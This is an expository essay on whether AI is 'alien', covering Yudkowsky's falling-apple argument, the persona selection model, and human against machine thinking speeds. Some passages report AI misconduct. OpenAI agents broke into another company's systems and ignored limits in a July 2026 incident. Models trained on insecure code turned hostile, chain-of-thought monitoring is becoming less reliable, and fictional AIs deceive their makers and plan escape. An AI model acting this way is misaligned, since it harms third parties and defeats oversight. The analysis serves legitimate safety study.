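500,000,000 × 365 ÷ 3 ≈ 60,000,000,000

times faster. That is six million times the speedup of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares later derived from transistors. A webcam takes about 30 pictures a second, so a machine with their speedup would get the equivalent of five and a half minutes of human thought per picture, compared with ten years in the story. But a machine can study a recording for as long as it likes. Whether it can learn physics from a few pictures depends mostly on what the pictures contain.

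### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He imagined a superintelligence that updates the probability of every hypothesis correctly as evidence arrives. Connected to a webcam, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. It might guess general relativity from one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

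The ideal behind this claim is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that covers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. A hypothesis *n* bits long starts with a weight of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* perfectly informative bits could make the right hypothesis the most probable one. If the laws of physics fit into 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, one picture in the story has more than 500 times as many bits as the laws do.

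Yudkowsky himself noted that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it. Solomonoff induction also needs infinite computing power. Besides the physical laws, the hypothesis has to explain the pixels, which means describing a camera, an apple and the light in the room. This description could take far more bits than the laws themselves.

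The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023) and agreed that the first pictures would be extremely informative. Two views of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and a few more would make constant acceleration likely. After that, extra frames quickly become less useful. The twenty-first adds almost nothing to the first twenty, and a better camera doesn't help if the relevant information never reaches it.

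Newton's law of gravity says that all masses attract one another, but a webcam can't detect this between apples. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart:

force = 6.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons.

If only the other apple's gravity acted on it, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because the calculation leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of that gravity. A video of two apples falling side by side even seems to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since they accelerate in the same direction rather than towards each other.

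Many other theories fit the video equally well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture. To measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. Astronomers found it in a tiny drift of Mercury's orbit and in starlight bending slightly around the sun during an eclipse.

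Near the end of the post, titotal revealed that the apparent photographs of an apple and of grass at the top were computer graphics. Neither of the programs that made them contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the images.

Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses. The theory predicts the same fall as Newton's law, so the video doesn't count against it, and a mind used to curved geometry might not find it much more complicated. But a theory is of little use when it is one of countless candidates. titotal asked whether the knowledge would let the machine achieve anything, and three frames are not enough for that. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost, briefly summarizes the story with a milder claim, that one or two frames reveal something like Galileo's law that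 falling objects accelerate at a constant rate. titotal accepted a claim almost as strong.

The story itself supports titotal's point about experiments. Its humans don't build anything in the outside world until they have read the senders' physics papers, which report experiments the senders had done. A fast and efficient reasoner would need fewer observations than human scientists, perhaps far fewer, but someone would still have to make the observations that distinguish between the remaining theories.

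### Four meanings of "alien"

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) found that people who call AI alien may be talking about its capabilities, its goals or its ideas, and added a fourth possibility about its concepts. Each possibility leads to different predictions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

#### An unfamiliar origin and capability profile

Pachocki's essay uses "alien" mainly in this sense. The unfamiliar origin is a fact that predicts little by itself, but the claim about capabilities can be tested. If it is right, a model's strengths and weaknesses will not go together as they do in people, and tests designed for people will give misleading results when used on models. Models good at advanced mathematics have given 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Fortune (2026) reported a similar contrast in a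 post that OpenAI published alongside Pachocki's essay. Agents had taken over much of the work of solving researchers' technical problems, yet more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

The claim would lose support if the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for models, and if success at one task predicted success at another as well for models as it does for people. A machine could then perform much better than any human without being alien in this sense.

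#### Goals that generalise differently

A model may behave well in situations like those in its training, then do something in a new situation that no person taught the same lessons would do. Bad behaviour alone doesn't show this, because people also apply their principles inconsistently, and an ambitious liar is dangerous without being alien. The test is whether knowledge of human character helps to predict the failure. If models go wrong in the ways that resentful, frightened or overconfident people do, that is evidence against their goals being alien, however much harm they cause.

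#### Ideas that people would not have reached

Pierucci and colleagues took this meaning from work by Artiles and others on "alien science", sensible research directions that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once somebody states such an idea, scientists can understand and test it like any other. One would therefore expect AI systems to produce results that specialists find surprising but can learn.

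Pierucci and colleagues mention a possible case from 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem in geometry. Outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument, so people can follow it. It is harder to determine whether people would have found it, because we can't observe how mathematics would have developed without the model. If experts recognised most such results as standard methods applied more persistently, that would count against the claim, because the results would then be a product of speed and throughput.

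#### Concepts that people cannot form

The possibility that Pierucci and colleagues added is the most radical. Let *M* be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* the ones that people can adequately express in concepts of their own. The remainder,

*X* = *M* \ *H*,

would consist of "xeno-representations", distinctions that affect what the model does but that match no human concept.

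To show that indescribable distinctions could exist, Pierucci and colleagues compared the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. All finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that there are too many ways of dividing those states into two groups to number them all like this. Most of these divisions therefore have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways of dividing them, so a description always exists but is usually far too long to use.

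The proof is correct, but it shows very little about AI, because it applies equally to the weather and the human brain. Most real numbers also have no finite description, and engineers never need those numbers. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledged that experiments would have to determine whether trained models use indescribable distinctions.

They set three conditions for a candidate xeno-representation. Researchers must be able to find the same pattern repeatedly, changing it must change what the model does, and attempts to describe its meaning must keep failing while the pattern stays stable. In one imagined experiment, researchers push a model's internal state step by step from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. A halfway point must exist geometrically, so it would be interesting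 only if the model's output changed there in a regular way that no human term captured. All the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical.

Researchers usually look inside models for concepts they can already name, such as truth or refusal, so finding these is weak evidence that models contain nothing else. Failing to describe a pattern is also weak evidence that it can't be described. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, but students now learn it in a term. The claim that some patterns are beyond human description would be less plausible if researchers kept finding good descriptions for patterns they once couldn't describe, but it is hard to see what could refute it completely.

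Mathematics may give an early indication of whether AI has alien concepts. According to Pierucci and colleagues, OpenAI announced in September 2026 a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a version that a computer can check. A program can confirm a proof that no person understands, but a proof that is merely too long to follow would not contain an alien concept.

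### Does "grown" mean "unlike people"?

Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, producing a system so complex that researchers can explain small mechanisms inside it but not its overall behaviour. He compared this research to neuroscience. He argued that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would.

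Being grown doesn't distinguish machines from people, who are grown in a more literal sense and whose brains nobody can fully explain either. The argument depends on the process being different, but different processes can produce similar results. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because both needed to form an image. Training might likewise produce something close to human judgement, particularly since people wrote the training material.

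But Pachocki only said that nobody can *assume* human-like generalisation. When someone has been honest about small sums of money, colleagues expect honesty about large ones too, partly because they share a biology and a similar upbringing with that person and have long experience of other people. A language model has neither the biology nor the upbringing, and people have had only a few years' experience of such systems. These differences support Pachocki's claim by removing a reason for confidence, but they give no reason to believe that models *will* generalise in an inhuman way.

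Pachocki's practical conclusions match this cautious reading. He wrote that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists, so being able to test alignment techniques may matter more than the techniques themselves. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring its models' chains of thought, but he reported that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Opaque serial depth is meant to bound this ability.

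His example from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, fits either reading. The agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them. Human employees also sometimes obey one rule and violate the spirit of the rest. The incident is evidence that the training generalised badly, and an alien mind is only one possible explanation for that.

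### Human writing and human characters

The most obvious objection to the analogy is that an alien would arrive knowing nothing about people, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of human categories and habits of argument, and a model that predicts it well will probably share many of them.

However, the text records what people said, not the mental processes that produced it, so a model could learn to produce the same words in another way. No person predicts the writing of millions of different authors, either. Later training rewards success at difficult tasks, and Pachocki warned that enough of it can teach a model to distort reasoning that looks well aligned until it justifies whatever achieves the goal. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect overlap with human thinking, especially where later training has changed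 the model least.

#### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed a theory of where this overlap comes from. They published it on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said that many others had discussed the idea before.

In pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns to predict all kinds of documents. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to keep track of what both of them know and want. It therefore learns to simulate a huge range of personas. Post-training, the phase that turns the model into a product, selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compared the model to an author and the Assistant to a character. On their account, the Assistant's traits explain most of what the system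 does.

The theory also predicts how training will generalise. For every question and answer in the training data, it asks what sort of character would give that answer, and it expects training to make the Assistant more like that character. This resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model initially gives a 98% probability to a well-meaning Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. Suppose also that a well-meaning Assistant would slip a security hole into code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of code with such a hole, the two possibilities have weights of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the probability of malice rises from 2% to about 51%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it equally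 often, and the probability of malice would have stayed at 2%.

Marks and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why models trained to write insecure code that the prompts had not requested became hostile in unrelated conversations, and why this did not happen when the training prompts requested such code. They thought the strict version, in which post-training is only this kind of updating, was somewhat too strong for the evidence.

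The theory supports some anthropomorphism. Marks and colleagues thought it might be a mistake to attribute goals and beliefs to the underlying model, but that attributing them to the Assistant makes as much sense as it does for a character in a novel. They expected dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. When researchers wrote the start of one Claude model's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world, and the model's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it.

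#### Alien mistakes and patchwork values

Some model behaviour looks nothing like human behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, a Claude model agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues, who describe the model as an author writing a character, attributed such cases to the author's limitations. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. Such errors would be evidence against the theory only if the text served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

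This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour supports it and much inhuman behaviour counts as a flaw in the performance. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance which mistakes an unskilled author would make.

Another difficulty is that the Assistant may not be a single human-like character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from pieces of many speakers' personas, which could leave it with a patchwork of values that nobody intended. The combination might resemble no human, so the Assistant's goals could become alien even though each piece is human in origin.

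#### Who is behind the mask?

The theory also leaves open whether the model has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues described a range of answers. At one end is the shoggoth view, in which the model only plays the Assistant and could drop the act to pursue goals that people might not understand. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets the persona selection model in this second way and calls the underlying model a simulator rather than a mind.

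The router view falls between the two. A system that developers reward for keeping users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that goal, and it would need only a simple mechanism for selecting personas to do so.

Marks and colleagues gave two reasons to expect most of the goals to come from the personas. Post-training may teach relatively little that is new. Adapting existing personas is also an easier way to meet the requirements of post-training than building a separate goal-seeking system, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It found internal patterns for character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training, and these patterns still influenced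 behaviour after post-training.

Other observations are harder to interpret. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss, it gave a probability of 88% to the side that would lead to a task it preferred and 1% to the side that would lead to a harmful one. Before post-training, the same model had typically split the probability about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text the model wrote as the user, but Marks and colleagues did not think that such findings settled which view is right.

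Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without studying any human games, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without personas. Marks and colleagues thought their theory might become less useful as post-training grows, particularly if developers train models for work unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Their impression was that it had not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably, but they did not measure this.

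### A library, a rival species or a blind mechanism

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are best understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and rejected the search for a mind in them. They compared the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. If they are right, asking whether a model is friendly or how it would behave if it escaped makes no more sense than asking the same about a library.

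This view explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, and it fits a chatbot that summarises a medical article. It fits an agent less well, because an agent can form a plan, run commands and try something else when the first attempt fails, which a library can't do. The view is also less reassuring than it may seem. Markets and bureaucracies regularly produce results that none of their members wanted, so even if a model is a cultural technology in its origins, its behaviour could still need monitoring.

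The word "alien" also carries associations that nobody has argued for. In the opening essay of *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a simple argument for worrying about AI, which is that it would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. He acknowledged that the argument is far from airtight. Members of a species share ancestors, compete for territory and have evolved to survive, but copies of a language model have no such history, and nothing in their training guarantees that they will be loyal to one another. The shoggoth image also suggests revolt, because Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants who rose against their makers.

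"That Alien Message" has the same problem. Its fast thinkers deceive their makers, stay united for half a billion years and plan their escape. This seems natural because they are human, so readers assume they feel fear and want freedom. The story can illustrate what speed and efficient reasoning might allow, but it provides no evidence about what an AI would want. Concern about dangerous AI doesn't depend on comparing it to a species, however, because a system with badly generalised goals and access to powerful tools could do great harm.

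People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a capable system as a blind mechanism. They often reason that a language model can't plan, calculate or mislead anyone because it only predicts the next word. But describing a system's parts doesn't limit what the whole can do. People prove theorems using neurons that only pass on pulses. Similarly, to predict correctly what follows "347 × 28 =", or the same problem with any other pair of numbers, a model needs some process equivalent to multiplication, and to continue a chess game well, it needs something equivalent to knowing the rules.

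The senders in Yudkowsky's story make this mistake. They teach the word "rock" to a civilisation that has already worked out much of their physics, and they take no precautions because they see no need. Someone who regards an agent as a glorified autocomplete may likewise give it passwords they would never give a stranger.

We can identify either mistake without settling whether the agent has a mind. In everyday use, "it wants to finish the task" is a prediction that the agent will try another method if the first fails, and "it only follows patterns" is a prediction that it will stop or repeat itself. Anyone can test these predictions by blocking the first method and seeing what the agent does.

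## Measured speeds of human and machine thought

Comparing a typist with a chess player, or either with a computer, requires a unit that doesn't depend on the task. Researchers mostly use the bit, the basic unit of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying which of eight equally likely options someone chose takes three such questions, so the choice conveys three bits. Choosing one of *n* equally likely options conveys log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. A predictable choice conveys less, because an observer could have guessed it.

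Psychologists soon applied this to people. In 1952, William Hick timed how quickly people responded to a signal while he varied the number of possible signals. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of that number. Each doubling of the options adds one bit and the same delay, which implies that people gain information at a constant rate however many options they face. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, so each doubling adds roughly a fifth of a second. Paul Fitts extended the method to movement by expressing the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and dividing it by the time people took. At their best, people reach 10 to 12 bits a second in tasks like this.

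### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements from the better part of a century and concluded that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

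English is so predictable that a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, and Shannon estimated that a letter conveys only about one bit. If all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would convey five or six bits. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

The typist's fingers might limit the measured rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One world-record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, nearly as long as the 7 seconds or so he then took to solve it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in information at about 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second.

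Competitive memorisers perform at similar rates. One champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, or 226 bits of information, in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. The competitor began recalling the order five minutes after first seeing the cards, so having to remember it for minutes rather than seconds did not lower the rate. Another champion memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits a second. These are world records, and most people would do far worse.

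The senses take in much more. A single cone cell, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them:

270 × 6,000,000 ≈ 1.6 billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister therefore estimated that people use about one bit in every hundred million that reach their senses. Measured at the optic nerve, the ratio would be ten million to one, because the retina compresses the image before sending it on and the nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can transmit about as much information as the whole person's behaviour expresses.

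Part of the explanation is that the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to proceed one step at a time. The retina sends out a million signals simultaneously. But when people have to do two tasks at once, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, and that researchers know almost nothing about why they can't.

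### Counting speech in syllables and in words

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured speech in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits a second, nearly four times Zheng and Meister's figure. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables people speak each second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives a range of 5 to 8 bits per syllable. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, which nearly cancels out the difference. To convey 39 bits a second, they would speak almost eight syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, and about five at 8 bits.

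The same speech gives a much lower figure when researchers count by words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) compares the 39 bits a second with an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also got 13 by applying the typist calculation to a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute. The difference comes from how much the listener can predict. Someone who has heard "Once upon a" can predict the next word, even though many other sounds could follow. A count that ignores this knowledge treats the word as new information.

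The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated 3 to 4 bits a second for cognitive control, the process by which people select what to attend to. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how briefly they appeared, then calculated capacity from participants' accuracy.

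Measuring reading speed in words per minute avoids the problem of prediction but treats every word as equal. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, mainly because fiction uses shorter words. According to Education Progress, most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Even when an experimenter removes the need for eye movements and chooses the best print size, people read no more than about 800 words a minute.

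Ordinary readers are probably limited by how fast they can understand language rather than by their eyes. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared silent reading with listening, which doesn't depend on the eyes, and found that people's reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently. Earlier studies had shown that listeners still understand recordings well at up to 275 words a minute, far faster than people normally talk.

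### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in Zheng and Meister's work, told The New York Times (2024) that they had omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He said including these would make the rate vastly higher, though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimated that describing a person's posture alone would take about 465 bits a second. The company has a commercial interest in large numbers because it sells high-capacity connections to the brain, but a gymnast clearly controls much more than 10 bits of movement each second.

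Whether this refutes the figure depends on what the figure is meant to measure. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke doesn't, however finely the muscles control it. A person solving a Rubik's cube may make only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while the hands, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism determine the details of each turn. Speech leaves out even more. When a couple plan a family dinner by saying "same as last year", the words convey few bits but bring to mind a whole menu and guest list that both already know.

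The figure of 10 bits a second therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to a task, not how much computing the brain does. The estimates in the section on calculations put the brain's computing speed at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second or more.

Many people feel that they think much faster than they can speak or type. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for developing Neuralink's brain implants, saying that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister consider the feeling an illusion. A person could think any of about a thousand different things in the next second, so all of them seem available at once, but they come one at a time. They predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do just as well.

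They also offered the game of Twenty Questions as a measure of thought without movement. If the guesser regularly wins, the twenty answers are enough to identify one of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) possible things. The other player thought of that thing in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits a second or less. This estimate counts only the information in the final choice and leaves out any ideas the player may have considered and rejected first.

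Jiang cautions that all the existing estimates come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, but doubts that such a stream could be thousands of times faster. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold while their main electrical rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because brains have to keep time with muscles, whose basic chemistry hardly changed. This is suggestive, but nobody has used these rhythms to time a thought. Brain implants haven't answered the question either. One that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed, but the decoding may well have been what limited it.

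Exceptional memory would be another way to exceed the limit. In 1970, a researcher reported that a woman could combine two patterns of 10,000 dots that she had seen on different days, as if laying one photograph over the other. She had looked at each for two minutes, which implies that she took in nearly 100 bits a second. No later study confirmed this kind of ability, and nobody has shown such a memory at the memory championships. Even if the report was accurate, it would raise the human maximum only about tenfold.

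### Tokens a second

The usual measure of a language model's speed is the number of tokens a service generates per second in a single answer. Providers often advertise the highest rate they can reach, so it matters who measured the speed.

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of its standard service. Only selected customers could use it at first. Together, these two maximums imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second (750 ÷ 14), close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for a typical large model in 2024.

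The fast service runs on equipment from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer and stores the model's weights on them. Cerebras (2026) says the model has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as on the standard service. If so, the extra speed comes entirely from the hardware. *The Sol Also Rises*, a mid-2026 commentary on OpenAI's plans, estimated that the existing fast modes of OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 ran at about 100 and 150 tokens a second, respectively.

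In May 2026 the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a different model, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. Digital Today reported that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median service. The median was therefore about 43 tokens a second.

Smaller models run even faster. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025) reports Cerebras's figure of about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120B, which has 120 billion weights. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip with an 8-billion-weight Llama model built permanently into its circuits, and said the chip could write about 17,000 tokens a second. This is a modest version of the dedicated chip proposed by the engineer in the discussion of Erdil's post, and it shows that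 the idea works at least for a small model.

At three quarters of a word per token, the Ultrafast service writes

750 × 0.75 ≈ 560 words per second.

Brysbaert's average reader manages 238 ÷ 60, or about 4 words a second, and 560 ÷ 4 = 140.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of human reading speed | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median service | 43 | 32 | 8 | Calculated from Artificial Analysis's measurement |
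| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 40 | 10 | Calculated from OpenAI's maxima |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 560 | 140 | OpenAI's maximum |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 740 | 185 | Artificial Analysis's measurement |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras | 3,000 | 2,250 | 570 | Cerebras's own figure |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 12,750 | 3,200 | Taalas's own figure |

Comparing the model's writing speed with human reading speed favors people, who read faster than they write. The typist produces 2 words a second, so the Ultrafast service writes about 280 times as fast. The calculation used for the typist puts the service's output at 560 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 2,800 bits a second. Zheng and Meister expected that roads would one day need to be redesigned for machines that think at thousands of bits a second, and machines have reached that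 rate at least in writing text. This calculation assumes that a model's prose is as hard to predict as human prose, and if it is more predictable, the true figure is lower.

### From writing speed to thinking speed

The ratios of 10 and 140 are correct for words, but they do not measure how fast GPT-5.6 Sol thinks compared with a person, or how long anyone waits for a solution. Much of what a reasoning model writes is working that a person would do silently or not at all. Suppose a puzzle takes someone 30 seconds and a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. On the standard service this takes 5,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 93 seconds, so the model is about three times slower than the person. On the Ultrafast service it takes under 7 seconds, so the model is more than four times faster.

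The difference can also go the other way, because a model reads its input in parallel. Digital Today gives times for a task with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output. An average reader would need more than half an hour to read the input, which is about 7,500 words. The Cerebras service delivered the complete answer in 5.6 seconds. Generating 500 tokens at 981 tokens a second takes only half a second, so the other five seconds must have gone on something else, such as processing the input or reasoning before the answer. The official service from Kimi's developer took 163.7 seconds, still much less time than a person would need to read the text. A person looking for one fact would skim, however, and might find it within a minute.

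Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. Cerebras compared the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of tasks from GDP-Val, which covers professional work in fields such as law, finance and engineering. The quality of the results matched, and the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster, although it can write 14 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that involves less waiting, it finished 6.9 times faster. At that rate, work that takes the other version an hour takes just under nine minutes. These are the vendor's own tests, but Cerebras had no reason to understate its advantage.

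Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of where the time went. If the writing really ran 14 times faster throughout, and *p* is the share of the original time that the model spent writing, then for the professional tasks

1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 14, so *p* ≈ 0.88.

The remaining 12% of the time, when the model isn't writing, would limit any further gain. Even if the model wrote instantly, it would finish the tasks only about 8.7 times as fast as on the standard service. For the exam questions, the same calculation puts writing at 92% of the time and the limit at about 12.6 times. Both limits could be higher, because 14 is a maximum and the actual increase in writing speed may have been smaller. If it was, the model spent an even larger share of its time writing, and faster hardware could help more.

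#### People and models on the same clock

The most direct way to compare speeds is to give people and machines the same task and the same amount of time. Wijk and colleagues did this in *RE-Bench* (2024), a study from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

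The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they had results early, but the experts made better use of extra time. Which group was faster therefore depended on how good a result one wanted, as Erdil had argued. The agents of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, so the point at which people overtook them will have moved. The study's method remains useful because a single ratio would not have shown that the lead changed.

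Speed is easier to see in games where both sides have to act in real time. Zheng and Meister estimate that a professional StarCraft player acts at about 10 bits a second. They note that programs may compete against people in StarCraft tournaments only if their rate of actions is capped at one people can sustain. Without the cap, a program could win through speed despite having worse judgement.

### Answers without written reasoning

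In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how well models do without a written chain of thought. He gave them fairly easy mathematics problems and had them answer at once. He then compared the results with how long each problem would take a person, to find the human solving time at which a model gets half the problems right.

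For Claude Opus 4.5, the length was about three and a half minutes, and it had doubled roughly every nine months across successive models. An immediate answer is only a few tokens, which take a fraction of a second to write at ordinary speeds, so the model was hundreds of times faster than the person in the comparison on the problems it solved. Greenblatt also found that recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem, which adds parallel work but no serial steps.

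However, the human times are only estimates. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical entrant in an American mathematics contest would need for each problem, and he acknowledged that real human times would be better. If the estimates are double the true times, the three and a half minutes shrink to less than two. The model also failed on half the problems of that length, and a person who answered instantly but was wrong half the time would not be considered a quick thinker. School mathematics may also be a favourable case, since a model has seen many similar problems in training and can recall part of what a contestant has to work out.

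Even so, the result suggests that models are fast at more than producing words. A person who spends three minutes on a sum works through many small steps, many of them on paper. For some problems, the model gets the same result from one run through its layers. For somewhat harder ones, it has to write out thousands of tokens and loses much of its speed advantage. The model can therefore be several hundred times faster than a person on one problem and slower on another that looks much like it.

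Greenblatt took his method from METR, whose *time horizon* is often mistaken for a measure of speed. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. The model may finish such a task in 20 minutes, or take two days if each of its tests runs for hours. A new model with twice the horizon of its predecessor can do harder work but may well be slower.

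## Measured access to information: holding, finding and sharing

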